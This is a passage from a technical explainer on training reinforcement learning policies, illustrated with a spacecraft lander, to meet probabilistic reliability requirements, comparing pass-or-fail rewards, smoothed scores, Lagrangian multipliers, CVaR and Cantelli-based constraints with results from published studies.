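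The formula is exact, but estimates of its value are noisy. Suppose the lander's policy drew the touchdown speed directly from policy A's distribution (mean 1.30 m/s, standard deviation 0.30 m/s), and training adjusted only the mean. Lowering the mean by 0.01 m/s would raise the pass rate by a little over 0.08 percentage points. The table gives the number of runs needed to estimate such a slope with a standard error of 10% of its value.

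| Reward | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 135,000 |
| Pass or fail, minus the pass rate | 10,000 |
| Safety margin, minus its average | 200 |

Subtracting the pass rate as a baseline removes most of the noise from the 99% of runs that pass. Even so, estimating the slope of the pass rate takes fifty times as many runs as estimating the slope of the average margin. That is one reason engineers train on margins, although the average margin ranks policies A and B in the wrong order.

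Without a baseline, a failed run contributes nothing to the estimate, even if only its last step broke a limit. Chen and colleagues propose a second estimator that multiplies each command's term by the estimated probability that the rest of the run stays within the limits, as long as no limit has been broken so far. A run that fails at step 200 still contributes through its earlier commands. Chen and colleagues prove that these multipliers vary less than the plain pass-or-fail outcome. Their proof leaves out the gradients that the multipliers scale, so they describe the lower variance of the full estimate as an intuition.

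### A flat score and how to smooth it

When a simulator's equations are differentiable, a program can calculate how a small change in the policy's parameters changes the touchdown speed of a particular run. These derivatives can speed up training considerably, but with a pass-or-fail score they are zero on either side of the limit. If the limit is 2.0 m/s, for example, a landing that slows from 2.05 to 2.04 m/s still fails. The score changes only at the limit, where it has no derivative.

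The derivative of each run's pass-or-fail score with respect to the policy parameters is zero almost everywhere, so averaging these derivatives over a million runs still gives zero, even though the pass rate depends on the parameters. A small change in the policy changes the pass rate by moving a few runs across the limit, and the derivatives of individual runs don't capture this effect. The policy gradient avoids this problem because it doesn't require differentiating the simulator or the score.

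One remedy is to replace the step with a smooth curve. A sigmoid of width $d$ gives a landing the score

$$S_d(v_T) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2.0 - v_T)/d}}$$

which is near 1 for a gentle landing, 0.5 at the limit and near 0 for a hard one. The width sets how far from the limit a landing can be and still affect the gradient. For policies A and B, the average scores are as follows. The last column gives the number of runs needed to estimate, again with a standard error of 10%, how fast policy A's score rises as all its landings become slightly slower.

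| Width $d$ | Policy A | Policy B | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 99.0% | 97.7% | – |
| 0.02 m/s | 99.0% | 97.7% | 9,000 |
| 0.1 m/s | 97.7% | 96.6% | 720 |
| 0.3 m/s | 88.0% | 88.8% | 43 |

A narrow curve gives almost the true pass rate, but only about one landing in a hundred is close enough to the limit for the curve to have a noticeable slope there. A wide curve gets information from most landings and needs very few of them, but it ranks policy B above policy A. The smoothed score is the pass rate a policy would have if every touchdown speed included an extra random error with a standard deviation of about $1.8d$. At a width of 0.3 m/s, that error is larger than the spread of either policy's touchdown speeds, so B's wider spread barely lowers its score. An engineer could start with a wide curve and narrow it during training.

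*Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (Peng, Duan et al., 2021) used a smoothed indicator to train a simulated car. The car had to follow another closely while keeping more than 2 metres away throughout 40 steps, with a probability of 99.9%. The method multiplied 40 smoothed scores, one per step, and differentiated the product through the model. The choice of curve matters more in a product, because a safe run that scored 0.99 at every step would total only 0.67. The paper's curve avoids most of this loss because it is close to 1 at the limit and falls just beyond it.

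Under mild assumptions, the smoothed gradient approaches the true gradient as the smoothing width shrinks to zero. Peng and colleagues used a small fixed width and reached the required pass rate in about 250 iterations, at least five times faster than with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO is a common policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. They used the smoothed score only for the gradient and estimated the pass rate by counting the runs that passed. This is sensible because it keeps the bias from smoothing out of the reported reliability.

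### A policy that never passes

At the start of training, a lander that fires its engine at random almost never lands softly. Engineers call this reward sparse because runs so rarely earn it. Usually every run in a batch scores zero, so the policy does not change, just as when a limit is tightened too far.

Gaudet, Linares and Furfaro (2018) faced this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Planetary Powered Descent and Landing*, where they trained a policy to land a simulated Mars lander with four throttleable engines. A good landing had to be within 5 metres of the target and slower than 2 m/s, with the lander nearly upright and hardly rotating. They judged that a policy rewarded only for such landings would never receive the reward in a realistic number of runs. If random commands produced a good landing once in ten million attempts, the chance of at least one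 in the 300,000 runs they used for training would be about 3%.

Gaudet and colleagues turned to shaping rewards, which score progress at every step. In the safest kind, an engineer assigns each state a number called a potential, such as minus its distance from the landing pad, and rewards the change in potential from one step to the next. Without discounting, these changes add up to the final potential minus the starting one. If every run ends at the same potential, the total does not depend on the route, so the best policy stays the same. The team tried several potentials without success.

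The reward function that worked set a target velocity for each position. This velocity directed the lander to a point 15 metres above the pad, slowed it on the way, and then brought it straight down. The lander lost reward for departing from this velocity, using thrust, or tilting too far, and it earned a bonus of 10 for a landing that met all the limits. It also received a small positive reward at every step, so that it could not gain by tilting past the limit to end the run early.

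The final bonus also needed its own discount factor, closer to 1 than the one for the shaping rewards. When both used the same factor, adding the bonus made performance worse. All these terms let an untrained policy learn, but the trained policy maximises their sum, and the pass rate affects that sum only through the bonus.

A curriculum makes the task easy at first and harder later, and can do so by changing only the pass limit. Zavoli and Federici (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Low-Thrust Trajectory Design of Interplanetary Missions*, trained policies to steer a spacecraft from Earth to Mars. They allowed a final position error of up to 1% of Mars's distance from the Sun in the first half of training and 0.1%, or about 250,000 km, in the second. A similar relative tolerance applied to the final velocity. The lander could train in the same way, with a touchdown limit that falls in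 stages from 10 m/s to 2.0 m/s. Each stage should give the next enough passing runs to build on.

### Starting near success: random annealing jump start

Another way to get early successes is to let an existing controller fly the first part of each run. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a detailed simulation from LandSpace, a Chinese rocket company. The 50-tonne rocket started about 2 km up, falling at 250 to 350 m/s and up to several hundred metres off target. The wind blew at up to 15 m/s, and the policy could not measure it. To succeed, the rocket had to land within 5 metres of the target along each horizontal axis and at no more than 1 m/s in any direction, with further limits on tilt, rotation and remaining mass. The rocket's existing controller met all these requirements in only 8% of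 runs.

That controller was still useful as a guide. In each training run, it flew for a random time, and then the learning policy took over. When the guide flew for most of the descent, the policy only had to manage the last part, where success was more likely. The maximum guide time started high, and the program shortened it slightly each time the recent success rate was at least 30%, until the policy flew every descent from the start.

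The random guide time distinguishes this method from a simpler schedule that shortens the guided part in fixed stages. At each new fixed stage, the policy suddenly has to start from unfamiliar states and may lose what it has learnt. A random guide time reduces this risk because each new range overlaps almost entirely with the last. Jiang and colleagues also tested a random guide time whose range never shrank. Success rose at first, then levelled off because the policy had too little practice at flying the whole descent.

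They did not use a pure pass-or-fail reward either. Every step before the end earned zero, because intermediate rewards tend to invite behaviour the engineer did not intend. A run that reached the ground earned

$$r_T = \max\{\, 3.5 - \log(1 + 0.1\, e_{\max}),\; 0 \,\}$$

where $e_{\max}$ is the largest of the final errors, each divided by its permitted value. The reward was never negative, since the policy might otherwise have learnt to delay the end of a run so that discounting shrank the penalty. The program also stopped any run that could no longer succeed even at full braking. On one engine, for example, a rocket falling at 60 m/s needs about 225 metres to stop.

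Even with this graded reward, plain PPO failed to learn the task. With the jump start, training reached a high success rate in all three repetitions. A second round used the first policy as the guide for a new policy, which learned to issue smoother commands that real actuators could follow more easily.

Jiang and colleagues tested this final policy from 1,000,000 starting conditions. It reached the ground in 99.53% of runs and met every limit in 97.39%. Most of the runs that didn't reach the ground ended because the rocket started climbing again, and a few because it ran out of fuel. The table shows how often the landings broke individual limits.

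| Limit | Share of landings that broke it |
|---|---|
| Vertical speed | 1.69% |
| Horizontal position, by axis | 0.70% and 0.56% |
| Horizontal speed, by axis | 0.66% and 0.61% |
| Tilt, by axis | 0.51% and 0.43% |
| Rotation rate, by axis | 0.45% and 0.45% |

These shares add up to about 6%, but only about 2.1% of landings broke any limit, so some must have broken several at once. Jiang and colleagues describe a small group of runs in which aggressive steering made the rocket unstable, and it landed far from the target.

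A rise from 8% to 97% is a strong result for the training method, but the policy still failed 2.6 times as often as a 99% requirement would allow. The study dates from 2024. *Curriculum-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Autonomous Rocket Landing under Atmospheric Uncertainty* lists later work on adaptive forms of PPO, steerable thrust and layered controllers, and warns against comparing headline success rates across studies with different starting states and touchdown rules.

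### A policy that almost never fails

Pass/fail scores also give little information once a policy passes nearly every time. At a failure probability of 0.1%, a batch of 100 runs contains no failure about 90% of the time. Every run in such a batch scores 1, so subtracting the batch average leaves zero for each run, and the estimated gradient is zero. Without that subtraction, the batch adds only noise to the gradient estimate.

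A batch with one failure in 100 is not much better. Each passing run has a weight of 0.01 and the failed run has a weight of −0.99. The update therefore makes all of the failed run's commands, perhaps 300, less probable, although only a few may have caused the hard landing. The harmless commands' contributions to the update cancel out only over many failures.

Measuring progress is just as expensive. If the failure probability is $q$, the relative standard error of an estimate from $N$ runs is

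$$\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{qN}}$$

Estimating a failure probability with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 9,900 runs when the probability is 1% and 99,900 when it is 0.1%. Estimating the gradient in the simplified lander example to the same relative precision takes roughly 10,000 and 100,000 runs. After each tenfold reduction in the failure probability, finding the next improvement takes about ten times as many runs.

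In practice, batches are often far smaller. Gaudet and colleagues updated their policy after every 120 runs, and at a failure probability of 0.1%, about 89% of such batches would contain no failure. Peng and colleagues simulated 4,096 runs per iteration, which would give about four failures per iteration at the same failure probability.

Smoothing also helps at this stage, because a passing landing at 1.95 m/s shows that the policy nearly failed. Chen and colleagues' estimator can also use passing runs that went through risky states. However, it needs a good estimate of the probability of success from each state, and a neural network must learn to distinguish 0.990 from 0.999 using the same rare failures. Another option is to simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correct for the difference.

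### Near misses and disasters

A pass-or-fail score treats all failures alike, as the requirement itself does. If the limit is 2.0 m/s, slowing from 12 m/s to 2.1 m/s does not raise the score, even when that is the natural route to passing. The policy may also learn not to brake in difficult cases. If a strong gust makes 2.0 m/s unattainable, no amount of braking will raise the score.

Near misses can make up a large share of failures. In Jiang and colleagues' test, 98.31% of landings met the vertical speed limit of 1 m/s, and 99% were at or below about 1.09 m/s. So about 40% of the landings that broke the limit exceeded it by less than 0.1 m/s.

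Their logarithmic reward distinguishes between these cases. A perfect landing earns 3.50, one whose worst error equals its limit earns 3.40, one at twice the limit earns 3.32, and one at twenty times the limit earns 2.40. Because the reward keeps falling far from the target, the policy can learn how to improve even from a bad crash. A narrow sigmoid would give it little to learn from, since the slope is nearly zero a few widths from the limit.

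A reward that rises steadily as landings improve has no jump at the pass limit. Improving a landing from twice the limit to just inside it therefore gains about as much reward as improving one from just inside it to perfect, although only the first change affects the pass rate. One compromise is to add a fixed bonus for passing, as Gaudet and colleagues did. Another is to include the severity of failure in the specification, for example by also requiring that the lander touch down below 4 m/s in 99.99% of landings.

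### Meeting a requirement without exceeding it

Even with a noise-free gradient, maximising the pass rate would solve a different problem from the one in the specification. Once the lander reaches a 99% pass rate, its designers may prefer to save fuel, but a policy trained only on the pass rate would burn any amount of extra fuel to go from 99.90% to 99.91%.

Engineers can combine fuel use and the pass rate in one score by giving the pass rate a fixed weight, but the policy with the best score may not be the one they want.

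| Policy | Pass rate | Fuel used |
|---|---|---|
| Economical | 98.0% | 50 kg |
| Moderate | 99.0% | 70 kg |
| Cautious | 99.9% | 80 kg |

The moderate policy uses the least fuel of those that meet the requirement. It beats the economical policy only if a percentage point of reliability is worth more than 20 kg of fuel, and it beats the cautious policy only if a point is worth less than about 11 kg. No weight satisfies both conditions, so training selects either the economical policy, which fails the requirement, or the cautious one, which burns 10 kg more fuel than necessary. Chen and colleagues note that a fixed weight is not guaranteed to solve the constrained problem outside special cases such as convex ones.

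The weight on the pass rate's gradient can instead depend on whether the policy already meets the requirement. In *Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System* (2020), this weight drops to zero once the pass rate reaches the required value, and training then improves only the ordinary reward.

Many algorithms change the weight gradually by adding up the shortfall from each iteration, which can make the weight overshoot. Peng and colleagues give the example of a 99.9% requirement, where the accumulated shortfall falls by only 0.001 per iteration even when the policy passes every run. A single early iteration with a 50% pass rate adds 0.499, which takes 499 perfect iterations to remove. In their simulations, policies that started out unsafe quickly became completely safe and then stayed too cautious, with poor rewards. Pausing the accumulation while the shortfall was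 large solved the problem.

Zavoli and Federici's spacecraft shows the opposite risk, that training uses up all the slack a limit allows. Their penalty began only when the final error exceeded the tolerance. The policy trained without disturbances achieved a final mass of 600 kg, with a position error at 99.9% of the tolerance. When they added random disturbances to the spacecraft's position and velocity, this policy failed in all 500 test runs. A policy trained with those disturbances succeeded in 80% of the test runs, and its final mass was 588 kg when flown without disturbances.

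That reliability requires the extra 12 kg. Some margin above the required pass rate is also worthwhile, because engineers can only estimate the rate from a limited number of runs in a simulator that differs from the real machine. If they train the lander to exactly 99.0%, a slightly worse engine could make it fail the requirement.

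## Constraining averages and tails in place of the pass rate

Constrained training maximises the reward while holding another quantity below a cap, so nobody has to decide in advance how many kilograms of fuel a percentage point of reliability is worth. Most algorithms cap the average cost of a run, and some cap the average over the worst runs or a combination of average and variance. Few cap the failure probability itself. The other caps do constrain it, but often much less tightly than the requirement demands.

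### Costs, caps and multipliers

The usual mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task is a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and command. A constrained Markov decision process adds a second number at each step, the cost, which is zero or more. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

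where $J_R$ is the expected total reward, $c_t$ the cost at step $t$, and $d$ the cap. The engineer chooses the cost. For the lander it could be 1 for each hard landing, the touchdown speed itself, or the number of steps spent tilted by more than 10 degrees. These choices lead to very different guarantees.

Many algorithms turn the constrained problem into an ordinary one with a Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

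The multiplier $\lambda$ is a penalty weight that the program adjusts as it trains. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Simulate a batch of runs with the current policy and record each run's reward and cost.
2. Update the policy's parameters to raise the average of reward minus $\lambda$ times cost.
3. Replace $\lambda$ with $\max\{0,\; \lambda + \alpha(\hat{J}_C - d)\}$, where $\hat{J}_C$ is the batch's average cost and $\alpha$ a small step size.

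The multiplier rises while the average cost exceeds its cap and falls otherwise. If the multiplier reaches zero, training ignores the cost. Engineers no longer have to guess the right weight, but they must still choose $\alpha$ and a starting value. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), which describes a widely used set of simulated test tasks, warns that a low starting value delays the search for safe policies and that a low step size slows convergence.

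Adjusting the multiplier still can't select the moderate policy from the earlier fuel comparison, which just met the 99% requirement using 70 kg. If each failed landing counts as 1 and the average is capped at 0.01, the multiplier stays near the value at which the economical policy (98.0%, 50 kg) and the cautious one (99.9%, 80 kg) score equally, and training switches between them. Randomly assigning the economical policy to 47% of flights and the cautious one to the rest would just meet the cap and use an average of only 66 kg. Whoever approves individual flights may still object, because each flight under the economical policy has a 2% chance of failure.

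### Why the multiplier oscillates

The third step adds up past violations, which control engineers call integral control. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) traced the method's swings to this sum. A small model of the lander shows how they arise. Suppose the average touchdown speed is capped at 1.30 m/s. Faster landings save fuel, so at each iteration the average speed changes by $0.05\,(4 - \lambda)$ m/s, rising when the multiplier $\lambda$ is below 4 and falling when it is above. The multiplier then changes by 5 times the difference between the new speed and the cap.

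| Iteration | Average speed | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.30 m/s | 0 |
| 3 | 1.71 m/s | 4.8 |
| 6 | 1.35 m/s | 8.1 |
| 9 | 0.89 m/s | 3.6 |
| 12 | 1.21 m/s | 0 |

The multiplier is highest just as the speed returns to the cap, so it keeps pushing the speed down after the violation has ended. By the time the multiplier has fallen enough to let the speed rise, the landings are wastefully slow. The multiplier then stays too low while the speed climbs past the cap again. The speed exceeds the cap in six of the twelve iterations, and the cycle repeats about every thirteen. Making the multiplier change more slowly does not easily fix this. Convergence proofs assume that it changes more slowly than the policy, but Stooke and colleagues point out that many iterations may then violate the cap before the penalty takes full effect.

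Their own remedy adds two terms to the sum of past violations, one proportional to the current violation and one to its rate of change. This is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which is common in industrial controllers. In the lander model, adding the proportional term alone is enough. If the program adds 10 times the current excess speed to the multiplier, the average speed peaks at 1.55 m/s and stays within 0.03 m/s of the cap from iteration 6 on. But the three gains need tuning, and *Safety-Gymnasium* notes that too large a proportional gain brings the oscillation back.

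Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, measured how often violations occurred during training. Their method starts with the cap at the policy's current cost and lowers it smoothly to the required value. It also estimates how much the cost is drifting for reasons other than the multiplier, and compensates. With PPO on two simulated driving tasks, CarPush and RacecarGoal, the violation rates were:

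| Multiplier update | CarPush | RacecarGoal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68% | 81% |
| PID | 62% | 72% |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 42% | 47% |

The best of these still exceeded the cap for over 40% of training. In a simulator these violations do no harm, but training may stop at a bad point in the cycle, so engineers have to check the saved policy itself. If the policy learns on real hardware, every violation during training happens on the physical system.

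### When an average cost is a failure probability

An expected-cost constraint expresses a reliability requirement exactly if a run incurs a cost of 1 and ends the first time it breaks any limit, and training does not discount that cost. Every run then has a total cost of 0 or 1, and the average of these totals is the share of runs that fail. A cap of 0.01 means a pass rate of at least 99%. The constraint also handles several limits together, since the first one broken triggers the cost.

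If a run continues after a failure and incurs a cost of 1 at every step over the limit, the average cost measures the expected number of such steps per run, not the probability of failure. Suppose 1% of runs break the tilt limit, each for 50 steps. The failure probability is 0.01, but the average cost is 0.5. Capping the average cost at 0.01 would still guarantee a failure probability of at most 0.01, because each failed run has a cost of at least 1. However, the cap would reject this policy even though it meets the requirement.

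Discounting causes a more dangerous error, because it makes failures look rarer than they are. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the cost of a failure at step 300 shrinks to about 0.05, just as the touchdown reward did. If every touchdown happens at step 300, a cap of 0.01 on the average discounted cost allows about 20% of landings to fail.

| Discount factor | Cost of a hard landing at step 300 | Failure probability that the cap allows |
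|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.049 | 20% |
| 0.999 | 0.741 | 1.35% |
| 0.9999 | 0.970 | 1.03% |
| 1 | 1 | 1% |

Shrinking the cap to 0.00049 would correct the first row only for touchdowns at step 300. A policy that touched down at step 400 could fail in 2.7% of landings and still satisfy the cap, so discounting rewards the policy for postponing a failure as well as for preventing it.

Runs that always end do not need a discount. For this reason, Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, set the cost discount to 1 in their experiments. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, trained their cost estimates with a discount factor of 0.99 on runs of up to 1,000 steps, but judged the finished policies by undiscounted totals. Over 1,000 steps, a cost of 1 per step adds up to about 100 with that discount and 1,000 without it.

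Even an exact cost of this kind is still a pass-or-fail score, with the same noise, so engineers often use a cost that varies with how hard the lander hits.

### What the average and the variance imply

Suppose the cost is the touchdown speed itself. Markov's inequality turns a cap on its average into a bound on the failure probability. For a cost $C$ that is never negative and a limit $\ell$,

$$P(C \ge \ell) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{\ell}$$

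Policy A lands at 1.30 m/s on average, so it fails in at most $1.30/2.0 = 65\%$ of landings. If more than 65% of landings reached 2.0 m/s, those landings alone would push the average above 1.30 m/s. Policy A actually fails in about 1% of landings, but a policy that landed at 2.0 m/s in 65% of cases and at zero in the rest would have the same average. To guarantee a 99% pass rate from the average alone, the average speed would have to be 0.02 m/s or lower.

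Adding the variance helps. Cantelli's inequality, which gave the worst-case pass rates for a fixed margin, can be written with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ as

$$P(C \ge \ell) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (\ell - \mu)^2}$$

For policy A the bound is $0.09/(0.09 + 0.49) = 15.5\%$. No tighter bound is possible from the mean and standard deviation alone, because a policy that landed at 2.0 m/s in 15.5% of cases and at 1.17 m/s in the others would match policy A on both.

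Markov's inequality also gives a tighter bound if the cost ignores gentle landings. Suppose the cost is the amount by which the landing speed exceeds 1.5 m/s, and zero for slower landings. A landing at the limit then has a cost of 0.5, and policy A's average cost is 0.045, so at most 9.1% of its landings fail. Measuring the excess from about 1.89 m/s instead, which is the best choice for policy A, lowers the bound to 2.5%. Using this best bound is equivalent to looking at the average over the worst landings.

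### The average of the worst landings

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome over a stated worst fraction of runs. For the worst fraction $\varepsilon$, a standard formula is

$$\text{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C) = \min_\eta \Big\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, C - \eta)\big] \Big\}$$

The best $\eta$ is the speed that separates the worst fraction of landings from the rest. If the worst 1% of landings average at most 2.0 m/s, no more than 1% can exceed 2.0 m/s. Otherwise every landing in the worst 1% would exceed 2.0 m/s, and so would their average.

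A policy can meet the requirement and still violate the CVaR constraint, as policy A does. Its worst 1% of landings have speeds of at least 1.998 m/s and average 2.10 m/s, so it violates a CVaR constraint at 2.0 m/s but would satisfy the same limit on the 99th percentile. With the same spread, its average speed would have to fall to 1.20 m/s to satisfy the CVaR constraint. The failure probability would then be about 0.4%, and the lander would presumably burn more fuel.

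Policy A's worst 2.5% of landings average exactly 2.0 m/s, so 2.5% is the tightest bound that CVaR can give for it.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure probability | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| Bound from CVaR | 2.5% | 5.8% |
| Bound from mean and variance (Cantelli) | 15.5% | 20.0% |
| Bound from the mean (Markov) | 65% | 60% |

The bound from the mean ranks the two policies in the wrong order, as the average margin does. The other two rank them correctly, but neither shows that policy A meets its requirement.

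Unlike the pass rate, CVaR also depends on how bad the failures are. If the worst 1% of landings all hit the ground at 2.1 m/s, their CVaR is 2.1 m/s, and if they all hit at 12 m/s, it is 12 m/s. *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (2025) chose CVaR because it distinguishes such tail events. Whether this is an advantage depends on the requirement, because if a lander already breaks up at 2.1 m/s, hitting the ground at 12 m/s is no worse.

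*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) describes CVaR as a coherent risk measure, which implies that the CVaR of a sum never exceeds the sum of the separate CVaRs. A percentile of a sum, however, can exceed the sum of the separate percentiles. Engineers who cap the CVaR of each of two loads on a landing leg therefore also cap the CVaR of the combined load, but they don't get the same guarantee from capping percentiles.

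Unlike a pass-or-fail score, CVaR improves when a hard landing slows from 2.5 to 2.4 m/s. It also provides a training signal in a batch with no failures, because every batch has a worst 1%. However, training must estimate the gradient from that 1%, about one run in a batch of 120. In the simplified lander whose policy sets only the average speed, estimating the slope of the CVaR with a standard error of 10% takes about 22,000 landings for policy A, compared with 10,000 for the pass-or-fail score with a baseline. The comparison reverses as the policy improves, because CVaR still needs 22,000 landings at a failure probability of 0.1%, while the pass-or-fail score needs about 100,000.

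Tangri and Calliess derive the same pattern more generally. For a batch of $N$ runs, the variance of pass-or-fail estimates relative to the signal scales as $1/(pN)$, where $p$ is the failure probability. For CVaR, the variance relative to the signal scales as $1/(\varepsilon N)$, and for the mean and variance of the cost, as $1/(fN)$, where $f$ is the share of runs with nonzero cost. For the lander, $f$ is 1 because every landing has a touchdown speed.

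### Tail constraints in simulation

The gap between averages and tails also appears in trained policies. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) trained 175 policies on five simulated navigation and walking tasks, with a cost designed to jump occasionally. For 18 of the policies, the average cost met the cap but the average over the worst 5% of runs did not. Each policy had only 20 test runs, so the worst 5% was a single run, which is little evidence about the tail. A policy that fails in 1% of runs has about an 82% chance of showing no failure in 20 runs.

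The same experiments suggest that controlling the tail can reduce return. On a navigation task, a version of PPO that gave extra weight to the highest-cost runs had a tail cost per step of 0.05, compared with 2.01 for PPO under an ordinary multiplier, but its return was 9% lower. On a hopping robot, it lowered the tail cost from 0.099 to 0.009, but its return was 83% lower. Hou and colleagues did not tune the two methods together, and the average cost fell as sharply as the tail cost, so some of the lost return may come from excessive caution in general.

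Tetteh and Fleming tested each policy on more runs (100). They set a cost cap of 25 per run and called a policy safe if its worst 10% of runs averaged no more than that. They first examined five algorithms that constrain only the average cost. On three navigation tasks, the worst 10% of runs averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the cap. The average cost over all runs also exceeded the cap in all but one of the nine combinations of algorithm and task, which weakens this evidence about average constraints. In the exception, the average cost was 19, but the worst 10% of runs averaged 139, and the return was 2.9, compared with 25.7 for the best algorithm on that task.

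They then trained a CVaR-based method, OQ-SAC. Its cost networks predict 16 quantiles of the future cost, and training penalizes the policy for the average of the four highest. The next table compares it with SAC-Lag, an ordinary Lagrangian method, on four robots with a speed limit and two navigation tasks. Each cell gives the return, followed by the average cost of the worst 10% of runs.

| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lag |
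|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 2,868; 0 | 3,255; 597 |
| Hopper | 2,877; 1.0 | 1,164; 97 |
| Ant | 2,656; 0.9 | 2,909; 6.1 |
| Walker | 1,617; 10.7 | 1,273; 6.8 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6; 358 | −0.2; 475 |
| PointButton1 | 1.2; 397 | −2.6; 245 |

On the robots, OQ-SAC sacrificed little return. On the ant, where both methods were safe, its return was 9% below SAC-Lag's. On the hopper, it was safer than SAC-Lag and earned a higher return. One of its five walker policies exceeded the tail cap. Tetteh and Fleming also counted how many runs stayed within the limit of 25. All runs did for a half-cheetah policy and 99.5% did for a walker policy, but only 7% did on PointButton1.

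The good results may not be due to CVaR. When Tetteh and Fleming replaced the tail penalty with a penalty on the average cost, the half-cheetah and hopper policies were still safe in every repetition. CVaR also did not solve the navigation tasks. On PointGoal1, a related task, they tried four ways of tightening the constraints, two of them based on the tail. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero while the worst 10% of runs still had costs above about 130. Tetteh and Fleming observe that tail control worked where policies could often produce runs that were both safe and high-scoring. But every such task involved a walking or running robot, so some other difference between these tasks and the navigation tasks could explain the pattern.

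### Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization

Tangri and Calliess built their method, Canary, on the mean and variance, which every costly run helps to estimate. Requiring Cantelli's bound to be at most the permitted failure probability $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\Big(\frac{1}{\varepsilon} - 1\Big)\,\sigma^2 \le (\ell - \mu)^2, \qquad \mu \le \ell$$

With $\varepsilon = 2\%$, the mean cost must lie 7 standard deviations below the limit. If costs were normally distributed, about 2 would be enough. For the lander, with $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the gap must be nearly 10 standard deviations. Policy A's spread would have to fall from 0.30 to 0.07 m/s, and no policy with a spread of 0.30 m/s could qualify, even with an average speed of zero.

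Standard algorithms need a cost for each step, but a variance depends on the square of the whole run's cost. Canary solves this by keeping a running total $y_t$ of the cost before step $t$. Without discounting, step $t$ adds $c_t^2 + 2 y_t c_t$ to the square of the total. If the costs are 1, 2 and 3, for example, the steps add 1, 8 and 27, which sum to $36 = 6^2$. The policy receives the running total as an extra input.

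Canary then follows constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an earlier method that limits how much each update can change the policy and predicts the new policy's costs from the old policy's runs. When no permitted update would satisfy both conditions, Canary ignores the reward. It first brings the mean cost below the limit and then tries to satisfy the Cantelli condition.

Tangri and Calliess tested the methods on three tasks, allowing 2% of runs to exceed the cost limit. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot must run fast on a limited battery. In PointGoal, a robot must reach targets around hazardous areas. IcyLake is a four-by-four grid with icy tiles to avoid. The comparison included ordinary PPO, CPO with a pass-or-fail cost, and two methods with CVaR constraints, CPPO and CVaR-CPO. Each method was trained 30 times per task. Each cell shows the violation rate over the second half of training,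 the share of the 30 repetitions with a violation rate at or below 2%, and the average return.

| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2%; 100%; 81 | 1.1%; 87%; 4.0 | 1.6%; 87%; 0.67 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8%; 0%; 123 | 1.5%; 87%; 6.4 | 2.0%; 53%; 0.93 |
| CPPO | 4.8%; 3%; 48 | 4.5%; 47%; 7.3 | 35.4%; 0%; 1.0 |
| CPO, pass or fail | 3.0%; 0%; 203 | 6.0%; 0%; 12.1 | 4.1%; 7%; 0.96 |
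| PPO, no constraint | 69.4%; 0%; 1,321 | 51.2%; 0%; 69.0 | 30.8%; 0%; 1.0 |

Canary had the lowest violation rate on every task, but its returns were 28% to 38% below those of CVaR-CPO. On PointGoal, the two methods were equally dependable across repetitions, so Canary's only advantage there was a somewhat lower violation rate. CPO had the only constraint equivalent to the requirement, yet its violation rate exceeded 2% on all three tasks. In principle, satisfying a CVaR constraint guarantees a violation rate of at most 2%, so the higher rates of CPPO and CVaR-CPO mean that training did not satisfy their constraints.

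Canary did not always satisfy its own constraint either. Every EcoAnt and PointGoal policy broke the Cantelli condition on average over the second half of training. The condition requires a gap of 7 standard deviations between mean and limit, but the median gap was 6.1 on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal. At those distances, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that violation rates are at most 2.6% and 3.8%, respectively. The measured rates were lower because the inequality allows for worse distributions than the ones that occurred, so these results are stronger evidence that the method is cautious than that its guarantee holds.

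Assuming a normal distribution would remove most of that caution, but it would have badly misled Tangri and Calliess. A normal distribution predicts about one violation in a billion runs on EcoAnt, at 6.1 standard deviations, and a few in ten million on PointGoal, at 5.0. The actual violation rates were about two million and thirty thousand times higher, respectively.

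## Constraining the failure probability itself

A chance constraint puts the reliability requirement into the training problem unchanged. If a run incurs a cost $c_t \ge 0$ at each step, $d$ is the limit on its total cost and $\delta$ is the permitted failure probability, training looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_\pi\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t c_t > d\Big) \le \delta$$

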